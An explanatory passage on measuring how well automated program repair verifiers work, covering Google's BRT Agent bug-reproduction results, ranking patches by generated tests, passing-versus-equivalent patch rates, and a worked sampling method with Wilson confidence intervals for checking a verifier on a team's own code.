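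*Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a test-writing agent, BRT Agent, on 80 of the human-reported bugs. One Gemini model plans the work, and a second, fine-tuned on Google's own code, writes the tests. The agent produced a valid fail-to-pass test for 28% of the bugs. This figure is generous because a bug counted as reproduced if any of 20 runs succeeded, and the agent was told which files the real fix had changed.

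LIBRO reproduced 33% of the Java bugs in its original evaluation, which used public code. Cheng and colleagues' adapted version reproduced only 10% of Google's bugs, even though they gave it the relevant files and a model trained on Google's code. The languages and models differed, so the drop can't be attributed to private code alone. Ahmed and Shinnar reported a lower rate, 4%, on IBM's private Java code, though most of those issues were feature requests. Newer models would probably do better on Google's bugs, as they have on SWT-Bench.

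BRT Agent wrote a test that failed on the buggy code for 85% of the bugs, but only about a third of those bugs had a test that also passed on the developers' fix. Without the fix, a developer would have seen only the failures. Results also varied by language (45% in Python, 28% in Java and 16% in C++), although these groups were small.

Even so, the generated tests were useful for choosing patches. Passerine wrote 20 patches per bug, and Cheng and colleagues ranked each patch by

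pass rate = (generated tests that the patch passes) / (generated tests that fail on the buggy code).

The top-ranked patch passed the developers' test in 70% of cases. This figure must refer only to the bugs for which at least one patch passed, not all 80, because Rondon and colleagues found that Passerine wrote a passing patch for only 25.6% of human-reported bugs in 20 attempts. Accepting every patch gave a precision of about 30%, so ranking the patches seems to have more than doubled the success rate. If about 20 bugs had a passing patch, the 95% interval for the 70% would be roughly 48% to 85%.

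The best cut-off accepted patches that passed at least 10% of the generated tests, which was often only one or two tests. It gave a precision of 90% and kept 60% of the correct patches. Near the strictest cut-off, precision reached 100%, but only 10% of the correct patches remained. Most of the tests were probably faulty and failed even correct patches, so requiring a patch to pass every test would have rejected nearly all the correct ones.

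Passing the developers' tests did not always mean a patch was right. Rondon and colleagues checked by hand whether Passerine's patches were equivalent to the developers' fixes. At least one patch passed the tests for 25.6% of human-reported bugs, but they found an equivalent patch for only 17.9%. For bugs reported by automated tools, the shares were 73% and 43%. The gap was widest for tests that failed only when run in a certain order, where the shares were 68% and 24%. A patch can be correct without being equivalent to the developers' fix, so these gaps may overstate how many passing patches were wrong.

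The Google studies test verifiers on private code in several languages, but not on code without tests. Every bug in Cheng and colleagues' set came with a developer-written test, and BRT Agent could search the repository for test files to extend. An untested project would have no examples for a generator to follow and no regression tests to catch patches that break something else. Accuracy is likely to be lower in such projects, but these studies don't measure the difference.

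### Checking a verifier on a team's own code

A team with a few well-tested modules can hide the tests for those modules, run the verifier, and check its verdicts against the hidden tests. This measures the verifier's accuracy without existing tests, but the tested modules may be cleaner or easier to test than the rest of the code.

Checking a random sample of patches by hand avoids this problem. Suppose reviewers inspect *n* accepted patches and find that a share *p* are correct. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the share of all accepted patches that are correct:

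(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If 90 of 100 accepted patches are correct, the interval is roughly 83% to 94%. Smaller samples are much less precise:

| Correct patches in the sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% |

A sample of 20 patches is enough to expose a very bad verifier, but not to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. The sample should include only one patch per issue, because patches for the same issue often share a mistake and so provide less information than the formula assumes.

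The team also needs to inspect some rejected patches to estimate how much the verifier helps. If 88% of the agent's patches were already correct, a verifier whose accepted patches are 90% correct is little better than accepting every patch. Suppose the verifier accepts 600 of 1,000 patches, and reviewers find 90 correct patches in a sample of 100 accepted ones and 30 in a sample of 100 rejected ones. Then about 540 of the accepted patches and 120 of the rejected ones are correct. The verifier accepts about 82% of the correct patches (540/660) and 18% of the incorrect ones (60/340), and the share of correct patches rises from 66% among all patches to 90% among accepted ones.

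The interval accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers routinely miss a certain kind of bug, a larger sample won't correct the error. Reviewers shouldn't know the verifier's result, and at least two of them should judge each difficult patch. OpenAI used five engineers per task in its audit of SWE-bench Pro, and they had the developers' fix for comparison, which reviewers of an open issue don't have.

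The result applies only to the agent and the kinds of issues in the sample. A team should draw a new sample if it changes the model that writes its patches, or starts using that model for feature requests as well as bugs.
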